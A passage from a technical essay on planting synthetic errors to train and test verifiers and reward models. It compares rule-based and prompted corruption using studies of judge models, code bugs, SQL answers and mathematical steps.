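Corruptions can also be graded by the number of altered facts. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) uses five versions of each of 100 reference answers. A language model first paraphrases the correct answer to produce A0. A program then marks the phrases that carry facts, leaves out any that share words with the question, and has a model rank the rest by importance. It divides the top-ranked phrases into four groups, each mixing more and less important ones. A language model then alters one group at a time, so A1 has the fewest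 errors and A4 has errors from all four groups. In one example, A1 moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by A4 the answer also replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

Gharsallah and colleagues then tested whether automatic graders gave lower scores at each level. They used Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the scores always fall as the errors increase. Six language-model judges had taus between −0.70 and −0.86, while methods that split an answer into separate claims and checked each one had taus between −0.94 and −0.96. The experiments, from 2025, used models such as GPT-4o-mini. All the graders could see the reference answer, which makes their task easier than a reward model's.

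These levels measure severity. A4 is more wrong than A1 but should be easier to reject, so a developer looking for hard negatives would start with A1. Some edits are also irrelevant to the question, and Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can change a side detail but keep the answer's main fact. In a blind comparison with versions written by a human expert, two evaluators had no clear joint preference in 82.5% of 80 cases. But their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.113 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of edit are equally good.

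Developers can also measure an error's difficulty after it is written, as the share of judge models that accept it. If four of five models accept a wrong solution, its difficulty is 0.8. For planted bugs, the equivalent measure is the share of repair attempts that fail. The judges should also see correct solutions, because a judge that accepts everything makes every error look hard to detect. Developers can also train the error-writing model to produce wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly.

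Selecting the hardest errors brings back the problem of label noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 corrupted solutions are still correct, and that the judges unanimously accept 18 of these and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. The hardest group, made up of the solutions all the judges accept, then contains 67 solutions, of which 18, or 27%, have a false label, compared with 2% of the whole set. This group needs the most careful checking, with tests or a comparison of final answers where possible, because the judges have already accepted every solution in it.

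### Hard to spot or likely to occur

An error that fools every judge may never appear in the policy's own solutions. The number of wrong solutions that get past a verifier depends on how often the policy makes each error and how often the verifier misses it. Suppose one error accounts for 20% of the policy's failures and the verifier misses it 10% of the time. Undetected cases of this error then make up 2% of all failures. If a much subtler error accounts for 0.1% of failures and the verifier misses it 90% of the time, its undetected cases make up only 0.09%. The first error leads to about 22 times as many undetected failures, but a developer who ranks errors by the share of judges fooled would train on the second.

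Qiu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about natural errors. Across their 14 models, accuracy on HaluText correlated strongly with accuracy on errors that models had made naturally, at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For agents that work through tasks in several steps, the correlation was only 0.17. A strong correlation shows that the benchmark ranks detectors in a useful order, but a knowledgeable model would do well on both planted and natural errors, so the correlation doesn't show that the planted errors are the ones a policy makes.

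Rare errors still matter because reinforcement learning also strengthens mistakes that the verifier misses. An error that causes 0.1% of failures at the start of training may be common by the end.

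## Testing whether planted errors resemble the policy's own

To test whether planted errors resemble a policy's own, a developer needs a sample of the policy's natural errors for comparison. Four comparisons are useful: the mix of error types, coverage, the probability that the corruption method assigns to each natural error, and the difference between a verifier's detection rates on planted and natural errors. These comparisons can lead to very different conclusions about the same data.

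### Four measures of likeness

The mix of error types is the easiest property to compare. The developer sorts the errors in both collections into categories and calculates the share in each. The table shows invented shares for the pens problem, whose correct answer is 144.

| Error | Policy's failures | Rule-based corruption | Prompted corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 20% | 90% | 50% |
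| Stops at the 36 pens returned | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Takes 20% of the wrong quantity | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| Anything else | 5% | 0% | 15% |

One number can summarise the difference between two mixes:

distance = ½ × Σ | policy's share − planted share |

The sum over categories gives the share of planted errors that would have to change category to match the policy's mix. It is 70% for the rule and 45% for the prompted model. The prompted errors are closer to the policy's overall, but they almost never include its most common mistake.

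This measure is limited by how well the categories distinguish errors. Both 12 × 15 = 170 and 12 × 15 = 937 are calculation slips, but few policies would write the second.

Coverage compares individual errors instead. For each natural error, the developer runs the corruption method many times from the point just before the wrong step and checks whether it produces the same wrong step at least once.

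The frequency of each error in the same samples estimates its probability given the problem and the preceding steps. For a rule, the developer can also calculate this probability from the rule's settings. For a prompted model, exact text matching underestimates it, because "20% of 180 = 46" and "a fifth of 180 is 46" are the same mistake in different words. Comparing the resulting values instead avoids most of this problem.

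A method can give the policy's errors a high probability and still plant absurd ones. For example, a method that stops at 36 half the time and writes nonsense the other half gives the policy's most common mistake a probability of 0.5. The developer can look for the nonsense by also calculating how probable the planted steps are under the policy.

To measure the detection gap, the developer runs one verifier on planted and natural errors, preferably on the same problems. If it rejects 95% of the planted errors and 60% of the natural ones, the gap is 35 points, and a test made of planted errors overstates how well the verifier will do in use. The developer also needs to know what share of correct solutions the verifier rejects, since a verifier that rejects everything has no gap. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the planted errors resemble the natural ones, because two unrelated kinds of mistake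 can be equally hard to detect.

### What coverage leaves out

If a method produces a particular error with probability q on each draw, the chance that the error appears at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Probability on each draw | 1 draw | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0003 | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |

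With 10,000 draws, an error of probability 0.0003 has 95% coverage, nearly the same as an error of probability 0.15. But a developer usually makes only one or a few corruptions of each solution for training, so the one-draw column describes the training data better. The rarer error is almost certainly missing from the training examples for that problem.

Coverage is therefore most useful for finding gaps. If an error doesn't appear in 10,000 draws, the method probably can't produce it or does so extremely rarely. If the error does appear, the developer still has to check how often it occurs.

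### The Berkeley experiment

Wu and colleagues measured coverage, probability and the detection gap on the same models, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy each of Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 on only correct solutions, and another copy of each on the mixture described earlier, in which an admission ("Ah! I made a mistake") and the correct step follow each planted error.

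The natural errors came from the copy trained on correct solutions. That copy is closely related to the model under test but not identical to it, so its errors only approximate that model's own.

To measure coverage, Wu and colleagues collected 100 faulty multiplication solutions, cut each one just before its first wrong step, and drew 10,000 errors from their rule-based injector at that point. Counting only exact matches, they found coverage of 95.3% for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

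Because coverage shows so little, they also looked at probabilities. The injector gave more than 15% probability to the exact error in 70% of Qwen2.5's faulty solutions and in 30% of gemma-3's. The injector's settings explain these surprisingly high probabilities for exact matches. On addition steps, it makes a carry error half the time, choosing at random among the columns where one is possible. With three such columns, each possible carry error has a probability of 0.5 / 3 = 0.17. The other edits spread their probability over so many digits that a particular wrong result rarely gets more than a few per cent. Most of Qwen2.5's errors were therefore probably carry errors.

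To test recognition, Wu and colleagues gave the copy trained on planted errors a solution that stopped immediately after its first mistake, and let it continue. They counted the mistake as recognised if the next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The results for multiplication show how little coverage predicted:

| Measure | Qwen2.5 | gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
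| Coverage of natural errors | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| Natural errors with probability above 15% | 70% | 30% |
| Planted errors recognised | 100% | 83% |
| Natural errors recognised | 78% | 20% |

The model with the higher coverage recognised far fewer natural errors. Probability in context ranks the two models in the right order, but this is weak support for that measure, since Qwen2.5 is a specialised mathematics model and was also much better at the task. Even Qwen2.5 corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

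The largest drop was in four-by-four Sudoku, where Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. But Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so the Sudoku injector may not have covered many of the natural errors.

As a result, training on planted errors did little for accuracy. It added less than five points in multiplication, and in Sudoku it added about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and nothing for gemma-3. Giving the recognition and correction steps more weight in training made no significant difference, and sampling the answers with more randomness didn't close the gap between planted and natural errors.

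### Why the natural errors were harder

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. Their injector corrupts a random step, whereas a model makes mistakes at particular steps, with particular numbers, and for reasons that depend on what came before. The same wrong result can therefore appear in both collections but in different contexts. Suppose a model usually drops a carry when there are two in a row. An injector that drops carries anywhere will sometimes reproduce that error, but most of its examples will come from additions the model usually gets right. A model trained on these examples can do well by flagging results that differ from the ones it would have produced.

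That strategy fails on natural errors because the result is the one the model would have written. This suggests that the model may also lack the skill to check the step, whatever errors it saw in training. Wu and colleagues suspected that checking a multiplication step might be about as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where it is easier to spot a move that breaks a rule than to avoid making one. Recognition of natural errors was still poor.

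The Sudoku results don't entirely rule out the second explanation. Wu and colleagues also counted a move as wrong if it filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. To catch such a move, a model has to work out every candidate for the cell, and the number entered may even match the finished grid. Without separate recognition rates for the two kinds of wrong move, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from context and how much from harder checking.

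If context is the main problem, a reward model trained on the same planted errors will have it too. If the problem is a shared weakness, a reward model that is larger or built from a different base model may avoid much of it. Reward models commonly start as copies of the policy, though, and those would not avoid it.

The study has other limits as evidence about reward models. Its models are very small by current standards, both tasks are toy problems, and the models learned to interrupt their own solutions rather than score finished ones. A reward model can read the whole solution, including any later contradiction, before scoring it. The size of the fall therefore may not carry over to reward models, but the weakness of coverage does, because it follows from the formula.

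### Real and rule-made bugs in the same circuits

A fair comparison of difficulty needs planted and natural errors in the same problems. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) does this for hardware code in Verilog, a language that describes a circuit as registers and the logic between them. Each test item pairs a specification with a correct module and a buggy one. Twelve language models were shown the specification with one module at a time and judged whether the module was correct without running it.

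Most of the real bugs are natural errors, made by Qwen2.5-Coder models that were trying to meet the specification. They would be on-policy for a reward model that judges those models. For 42 designs, Mahmud also had a rule-based mutant of the same correct module. A program made each mutant with one small change, such as flipping an equality or swapping the two outcomes of a condition. The twelve reviewers made 42 × 12 = 504 judgements of each kind of bug.

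| Kind of bug | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real, written by a model | 28 of 504 | 5.6% |
| Mutant, made by a rule | 9 of 504 | 1.8% |

Reviewers missed the real bugs about three times as often as the mutants. Ten of the twelve reviewers missed more real bugs than mutants. One weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on mutants, but without it the miss rates are still 4.1% and 1.1%. The difference is statistically significant in Mahmud's test. However, the test pools judgements of the same 42 designs, and a difficult bug can fool several reviewers at once, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 504 separate bugs would provide.

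Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible token, while a real bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but miss rates varied by rule, which fits the idea that the edit itself matters. In the full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed 5.0% of those that swapped the outcomes of a condition, nearly the rate for real bugs. They missed 1 of 168 mutants that replaced an operator, and none of 132 that swapped one logical operation for another. A developer who only swapped condition outcomes would have found almost no difference in detection between mutants and real bugs, though the planted errors would still all be of one type.

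A reviewer can also have a low miss rate because it rejects too much code. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs in the main set of 114 designs, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct modules. On the 42 shared designs, reviewers wrongly rejected an average of 22% of the correct modules when they saw them alongside real bugs and 21% when they saw them alongside mutants. The difference in miss rates between real bugs and mutants is therefore not due to a general change in how readily the reviewers rejected code.

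Natural errors need checking as carefully as planted ones, because tests can fail correct code. Mahmud began with 120 designs and relied on a simulator to confirm that each buggy module failed its tests. On inspection, six of the modules that failed by a small margin were logically equivalent to the correct version. Three contained an explicit delay that made the output arrive late in the simulation, and the other three differed only in how the simulator set initial values.

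Those six modules made up 5% of the designs but produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Their labels were wrong, and the reviewers had mostly judged them correctly. The false labels also made most reviewers seem to miss between 30% and 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator. All those misses came from the three modules with delays, and nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the generator's other bugs.

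This kind of noise widens the detection gap by making natural errors look harder to detect than they are. Mahmud removed the six modules before the comparison above. Answer checks that reject correct solutions can widen the gap in the same way.

The study didn't include prompted corruption, so it can't show whether bugs a model writes on purpose would be harder to spot than rule-made ones. It also didn't train a verifier, so its result concerns testing, and implies that a verifier's score on rule-made mutants is likely to be too high.

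### Planted errors in database answers

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) examines a system that answers questions by writing database queries. The system gives each answer a confidence score, then shows the answer with or without a warning, or withholds it. The score combines automatic checks, such as whether the tables in the query exist, with a judge model's findings and the agreement among five sampled answers. Venkat and Anjali, who founded the company that develops the system, report that the score worked poorly.

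They started with answers labelled correct and used rules to plant eight kinds of error, with 60 examples of each. When an edit changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so that the text didn't contradict the query. This is the database equivalent of redoing the steps after an error.

The system withheld every answer with an error that an automatic check could catch, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist. Catching the other four kinds of error depends on the judge model. The last column shows how often the system withheld the same answers before the edit, when they were still correct.

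| Planted error | Withheld after the edit | Withheld before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Date or year shifted by one year | 90% | 42% |
| Wrong kind of total, such as an average for a sum | 75% | 38% |
| Sort order or comparison reversed | 75% | 33% |
| Half the rows or the last column missing | 70% | 33% |

GPT-5.1 also produced 410 wrong answers of its own on BIRD, the benchmark these answers came from, and the system withheld 43.7% of them. Subtracting that figure from the 70% to 90% for planted errors would be misleading because the two measure different things. Each planted error is of a type that one of the checks was designed to catch, and it sits in an otherwise correct answer to a question the model could handle. The model's own wrong answers can have any cause and come from questions it found difficult.

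A fairer comparison accounts for how often the system withholds good answers. Planting an error raised the share withheld by between 37 and 48 points. The system withheld 43.7% of real wrong answers and 35.7% of correct ones, a difference of only 8 points. The real answers still come from different questions, so not all of the remaining difference between planted and real errors is due to the kind of error. But it is large enough that the planted errors would have given a badly misleading picture of the system.

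Venkat and Anjali describe a natural error that shows what the planted types lack. It comes from a trial with an organisation's chemical records, outside the measured experiments. A user asked how many pounds of water the organisation used each year. The model took "used" as something to look up in the storage reports, and added up the weights of products that listed water as an ingredient. The table existed, the addition was right and every number in the answer came from the database. The model made the same choice in repeated runs. An expert later explained that "used" meant the weight of water in the products that had been handed out, which required a different set of tables.

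No small edit to a correct query produces that answer. Any check based on agreement also misses the error, because every sample contains the same misunderstanding. But if a developer plants an error in one of five agreeing answers, the altered answer disagrees with the other four. A verifier that compares several solutions to the same problem may therefore perform much better on planted errors than on the policy's own.

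A language model labelled the answers in this study as right or wrong. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the same answers with a rebuilt version of the labeller, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The 43.7% is therefore based partly on answers whose correctness is uncertain. The system also separated right from wrong answers poorly on Spider, a second benchmark, where it withheld 54.8% of wrong answers and 49.0% of correct ones.

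### Prompted mutants and human bugs in Java

The hardware and database studies both planted errors by rule. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared rules with prompted models directly in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, using 851 real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, they took the repaired program, had each method corrupt it, and compared which tests failed. A method "detects" a real bug if at least one of its corrupted programs, called mutants, fails the tests that reveal the bug.

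On average, prompted methods detected 76% of the bugs and rule-based tools detected 44%. The rule-based average combines two very different tools, Major and PIT, so their separate results are more useful. PIT produced about sixteen times as many mutants as Major but detected far fewer bugs, which means an average weighted by number of mutants mostly reflects PIT. The paper also gives a rule-based average of 41.64%, which is exactly what this weighting produces. The prompted methods in the table all use DeepSeek-V3, a large open model.

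| Method | Real bugs detected | Average similarity to the bug |
|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 40.1% | 23.0% |
| Major (rules) | 66.9% | 35.5% |
| BugFarm (prompted) | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| LLMorpheus (prompted) | 69.3% | 26.0% |
| LLMut (prompted) | 91.1% | 59.8% |

Wang and colleagues designed the LLMut prompt for the study. It gives the model the surrounding function, the code to change and six examples of real bugs from another collection. Only LLMut clearly beat Major, the better rule-based tool. LLMorpheus detected slightly more bugs than Major, and BugFarm detected fewer. The choice of model also mattered, because LLMut detected only 38.5% of bugs with StarChat, a weak model with 16 billion parameters.

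The last column uses the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that a mutant fails with the tests that the real bug fails:

similarity = (tests that both fail) / √(tests the mutant fails × tests the bug fails)

If a bug fails two tests, and a mutant fails those two and six others, the similarity is 2 / √(8 × 2) = 0.5. A similarity of 1 means the two fail the same tests, though their code can still differ.

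Detection has the same weakness as coverage, because one successful mutant is enough no matter how many others miss. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the coupling rate, the share of mutants that fail at least one test that reveals the bug. It was 38.9% for Major and 50.8% for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3, a smaller advantage for prompting than in detection.

Some of the advantage could come from memory, since most of the bugs are old and public and the language models may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues guarded against this with 246 bugs from programming contests held in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Of these, LLMut with GPT-4o detected 208 and Major detected 138, so memory can't explain the whole difference. LLMorpheus with the same model detected 124 and BugFarm 117, both fewer than Major.

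Prompted mutants were also more varied. Major changed a single element of the program's syntax tree in 69% of its edits, compared with 46% for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3. LLMut's mutants introduced 49 kinds of syntax element that were new to the code they replaced, while Major's introduced two. Greater variety gives a method more ways to match a real bug, but also more ways to fail.

| Average result | Rules | Prompted models |
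|---|---|---|
| Mutants that compile | 99.9% | 67.2% |
| Duplicates, as a share of all mutants | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Equivalent mutants, as a share of the distinct ones that compile | 1.1% | 4.7% |

A duplicate is identical to the original code or to another mutant. From 100 attempts, these averages leave about 99 usable mutants for rules and 55 for prompted models. Developers can remove uncompilable and duplicate mutants automatically, so these mainly waste computing time. Equivalent mutants, which are correct by accident, are a more serious problem for a reward model. People checked only about 96 mutants per method and found 2 equivalent ones for Major and 6 for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3, so the rates are rough estimates.

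The results favour a good prompt over rules for imitating real bugs in code, but people wrote those bugs. A method could match them closely and still match a policy's errors badly. Programmers forget special cases, misunderstand old code and make changes in one place but not another. A language model that writes a whole function at once may fail in other ways, such as calling a method that doesn't exist. This was the most common fault Wang and colleagues found in the mutants that failed to compile.

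Their procedure would work almost unchanged for policies. A developer could collect the policy's failed programs, corrupt correct solutions to the same tasks, and compare which tests fail. For mathematics, a cruder version is to compare the distributions of wrong final answers. If the policy usually answers 36 to the pens problem and the corrupted solutions usually give 150, the two sets of errors differ, even if the solutions are worded similarly.

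### Matching the policy's failures

The direct remedy is to collect some of the policy's failures, confirm that they are wrong, and adjust the planted errors to match. A person or a strong model finds the first mistake in each failure and sorts it by type. A few hundred failures are enough to estimate roughly how common each type is. With 200, an error type that makes up 20% of the sample has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

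If the planted errors include every important type in the wrong proportions, the developer can reweight them. Each planted error gets a weight equal to its type's share among the policy's failures divided by its share among the planted errors. For 10,000 prompted corruptions with the invented mix from the pens problem, the weights are:

| Error | Planted examples | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
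| Calculation slip | 5,000 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| Stops at the 36 pens returned | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Takes 20% of the wrong quantity | 3,000 | 0.83 | 2,500 |
| Anything else | 1,500 | 0.33 | 500 |

The weighted totals match the policy's mix, but half of the training signal now comes from 500 examples. The effective sample size is about 1,900 by a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², so the weighted set is about as informative for estimating an average as 1,900 equally weighted examples. Reweighting also can't add error types that the method never produces.

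Generating more errors of the missing type is therefore usually better than giving a few examples large weights. Sometimes a rule can do this. For example, the developer can use the earlier rule that deletes the last line to produce thousands of solutions that stop too soon with little compute, and prompt a model to write only the misunderstandings.

For errors that no rule can express, the developer can include some of the policy's failures as examples in the corruption prompt. The available evidence gives little reason to assume this will work. When Wang and colleagues removed the six real bugs from their prompt, detection on a subset of the Java bugs went from 85.0% to 84.7% with GPT-4o and from 85.5% to 85.8% with DeepSeek-V3. But those were general examples, not chosen to match the bugs in the test. The policy's own failures may have more influence, especially if each example comes from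 a problem like the one in the prompt.

Matching error types does not solve the problem of context that Wu and colleagues identified. The planted set can have the right share of calculation slips but have them all in calculations that the policy usually gets right. The developer can also sort failures by circumstance, such as the length of the solution or the kind of step, but the groups soon become small. Four types and five circumstances make 20 groups, so 200 failures would average only ten per group.

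A classifier can replace the hand-made groups. The developer trains it on equal numbers of planted and natural errors, and gives each planted error the weight p / (1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the error is natural. The classifier uses whatever features separate the two collections, so surface traces can distort the weights. If it separates the collections almost perfectly on new examples, nearly every planted error gets a weight close to zero. Reweighting then leaves few usable planted errors, and the developer needs a different way to plant them.

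The developer should set aside some of the natural failures when adjusting the planted errors. After training the verifier on the adjusted errors, the developer can measure how often it detects the held-out failures and how often it wrongly rejects the policy's correct solutions. If the detection gap has narrowed without more false rejections, the adjustment has helped. The measurement is valid only for the policy that produced the failures, so the developer needs to repeat it with fresh samples as reinforcement learning changes the policy.

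## What models learn from each kind of mistake

How realistic a planted error looks doesn't reliably predict how useful it is for training, so the decisive test is to train models on each kind of error and compare the results. Most of the controlled tests come from software engineering and involve training agents to repair programs, rather than reward models to judge them. This limits how far their rankings of error types apply to reward models.

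### Four ways to break a function

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, built a system that breaks working code in 128 public Python projects and keeps each change that makes a previously passing test fail. They compared four ways of making the changes:

- A rule edits a function's syntax tree, for example by removing a loop or changing an operator.
- A prompted model sees a function and adds a bug on request.
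- A model sees only the function's header and description and writes the code again. Nobody asks it for a bug, so its mistakes are natural errors.
- A model takes a real change from the project's history and undoes it in the current code, which brings back whatever people had fixed or improved.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to repair 1,000 bugs of each kind, working from bug reports written by a language model. Yang and colleagues recorded its successful repairs as sequences of commands and edits. For each kind of bug, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 507 of these repairs, because the kind with the fewest had only 507. They tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in public Python projects.

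| Source of the bugs | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Lines edited (median) | Repaired by Claude | Test problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug requested from a model | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 | 802 | 5.7% ± 1.5 |
| Rule | 40.2% | 0.00¢ | 5 | 745 | 8.6% ± 1.8 |
| Function rewritten, no bug requested | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 | 507 | 8.8% ± 1.7 |
| Real change undone | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 | 557 | 9.2% ± 1.7 |

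Dividing the cost by the yield gives about 0.7¢ for each requested bug that breaks a test, 11¢ for a rewritten function and 16¢ for an undone change, not counting the cost of running the tests.

The requested bugs had the highest yield but the worst training result. Rule-made bugs worked about as well as those from the two resource-intensive methods, whose small leads are well within the error margins. Even the gap between rule-made and requested bugs is uncertain. It is about 15 of the 500 test problems, and the error margins overlap slightly (5.7 ± 1.5 and 8.6 ± 1.8).

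The requested bugs probably didn't give a worse result because they were too easy. Claude repaired 80% of them, but it also repaired almost 75% of the rule-made bugs, which were nearly as small and gave a better result. Yang and colleagues also tested difficulty separately. They had a trained model rate the bugs and built four training sets of 500 repairs, each harder on average than the last. The resulting models solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of the test problems, with no clear trend. Lack of variety is another possible reason, but this experiment doesn't test it.

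The 7B model learns by imitating how Claude finds and repairs the fault, so a bug is useful if it leads Claude to demonstrate good work. A reward model trained on the same bugs would instead learn whatever distinguishes the working code from the broken code. An odd style in the broken code might only shorten Claude's search, but it could teach a reward model to judge style. The experiment also leaves out every bug that Claude failed to repair, and those may include some of the best hard negatives for a reward model.

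### Asking for a bug or for a feature

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs an agent added on purpose with bugs it caused by accident. Both conditions used the same 128 projects and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that could read files, edit them and run commands. In one condition, the agent had to add a subtle bug that would break an existing test and that nobody could reliably find by reading the code. In the other, it had to choose and build a new feature, with related changes in at least two files, without breaking anything. If a test failed anyway, the researchers kept the result as a bug.

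A language model sorted the bugs into ten types. Most requested bugs involved either faulty record-keeping, such as stale stored values, or one part of a program unexpectedly changing data that another part uses. SWE-smith's bugs were mainly errors in logic and conditions. The feature bugs were spread more evenly across the types, much like bugs in code that people wrote.

Sonwane and colleagues see the narrow range as a weakness of asking a model for bugs. A simpler explanation is that their prompt suggests five kinds of bug, all involving shared or unexpectedly altered data. A prompt with other suggestions might have produced a different mix.

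The feature bugs resemble real ones in type but not in size. On average, the change that introduced a feature bug touched 4.2 files and contained 4,376 tokens, about half of them probably documentation. The averages were 1.3 files and 435 tokens for requested bugs, and 1.2 files and 394 tokens for the real problems in SWE-bench Verified. A reward model trained on working projects and their feature-bug versions could learn to reject large changes.

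Some of the feature bugs may not be bugs. In one example, the agent added a source of technology terms to Faker, a library that generates made-up data, and a test failed because it compared the available sources with a fixed list. In another, a change to Pygments, which colours program code, failed a test whose message congratulates the programmer on improving the contrast between colours. An agent can still learn from tracing such failures, but a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to treat improvements as mistakes. A failed test is good evidence of an error only if the behaviour it checks was supposed to stay the same.

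Three models tried to repair each kind of bug:

| Solver | Human edits undone | SWE-smith | Requested bugs | Feature bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |

All three models solved fewer of the requested bugs than of SWE-smith's, by 10 to 16 points. Requested mistakes therefore aren't necessarily easy to fix, at least when the model writing them can explore a whole project and run its tests. Sonwane and colleagues describe the feature bugs as the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o solved more of them than of the requested bugs.

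The harder requested bugs were still poor training material. Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 repairs that Claude had made to undone human edits and SWE-smith bugs. They then trained copies of that model on 1,200 more repairs each, using a single source for each copy, and tested each copy three times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source for the second round | Solved, average of three runs | Solved in all three runs |
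|---|---|---|
| No second round | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| Requested bugs | 49.9% | 33.0% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| Human edits undone | 50.7% | 36.6% |
| Feature bugs | 51.9% | 39.4% |

Training on requested bugs left the average unchanged and made the model less consistent, while training on feature bugs raised the average by two points, or about ten problems. This small gain did not recur in a model with 14 billion parameters, whose average fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the second round on feature bugs. Reinforcement learning on the feature bugs did slightly better, reaching 52.4% with the larger model and 42.2% with the smaller. Sonwane and colleagues report no matching run on requested bugs, so these results don't show that accidental mistakes suit reinforcement learning better.

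Some of the headline figures in *BugPilot* are inconsistent. The abstract gives 54.6% for the best 14-billion-parameter model, but the results give 45.3%. The 54.6% is the larger model's score, which one passage gives as 54.9%. In the abstract, feature bugs win with 1,200 examples against 3,000, but the introduction gives 1,200 against 2,300. The methods section describes second rounds of equal size, so the two-point gain is better read as a comparison on equal amounts of data.

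The feature bugs are natural errors made by Claude, so they would be on-policy only for a reward model that judges Claude's code. Sonwane and colleagues also point out that the method stops working when the agent becomes good enough not to break tests, and they suggest having the model being trained build the features itself. For a reward model, this would mean collecting the policy's own failures on tasks where tests can detect them.

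### The price of accidental mistakes

Waiting for an agent to make a mistake uses many tokens. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens several methods used per bug, starting from the same files. The ranges come from using different models to write the bugs.

| Method | Tokens per bug |
|---|---|
| Bug requested from a model | 4,460–10,230 |
| Model trained to write bugs | 17,450 |
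| Function rewritten, no bug requested | 34,920–62,820 |
| Feature added by an agent | 2,290,000 |

An accidental feature bug used at least 220 times as many tokens as a requested bug. None of these studies compared the methods using the same number of tokens, so it's unclear whether one feature bug is more useful than a few hundred requested bugs. Rule-based corruption needs no tokens, which makes its good result in the SWE-smith comparison more impressive.

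Chen and colleagues also had four newer models repair the bugs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the bugs, feature bugs were clearly harder than requested ones for only one of the four. Two solved slightly more of the feature bugs, and the fourth did about equally well on both. But the feature-bug sample seems to have been very small, since every solve rate for it is a multiple of 1/29.

The same experiment shows why difficulty is a poor sign of realism. The four solvers repaired between 70% and 97% of the real problems in SWE-bench Verified, and fewer of every kind of synthetic bug. (The real problems and their fixes are public, so the solvers may have seen some of them in training.)

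### A direct comparison on a mathematical verifier

Far fewer studies directly compare the two kinds of corruption on verifiers. *FG-PRM*, for instance, compared prompted errors with human and automatic labels, not with rule-based errors. Akbar, Al Farouq and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in *Early Study of Self-Perturbation Learning (SPL) Method for Mathematical Reasoning Verification*. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to distinguish correct mathematical steps from corrupted ones.

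Akbar and colleagues' rule replaces tokens with others that have similar word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. For the prompted version, they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to write plausible but incorrect steps. They compared both verifiers with a supervised baseline on the MATH-WD-Lite benchmark.

| Training data | Number of samples | Score |
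|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | – | 0.2750 |
| Embedding swaps | 2,000,000 | 0.3063 |
| Prompted errors | 100,000 | 0.3812 |

Prompted errors gave the best score with a twentieth as many samples as the swaps. More data usually helps, so the difference in size makes the result more favourable to prompting. But it doesn't show that one prompted error is as useful as twenty swaps, because a verifier might learn to catch the swaps from the first 100,000 and gain almost nothing from the other 1.9 million. Training separately on 100,000 samples of each kind would compare their quality, and adding samples in stages would show when more of each kind stops helping.

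The size of the lead is also uncertain. The three scores match 44, 49 and 61 correct answers out of 160, which suggests that the benchmark has about 160 items if the score is simple accuracy. The lead over the swaps would then be 12 items, or 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

The rule is also a weak example of rule-based corruption. Replacing "sine" with "cosine" usually makes a step wrong, but replacing "sum" with "total" doesn't, and embedding similarity can't separate the two cases. A swap can also produce an ungrammatical sentence, which a verifier can reject without doing any mathematics. The rules described earlier avoid many of these problems because they check their preconditions and recompute the later steps. The result is therefore modest evidence that a prompt beats a crude rule on a small verifier.

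### When a rule is enough

The best evidence for rule-based corruption comes from a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues. They trained small models from scratch on solutions with or without planted mistakes, and every mistake was immediately retracted. All the models trained on the same total number of tokens, so those trained on solutions with mistakes, which are longer, saw fewer problems.

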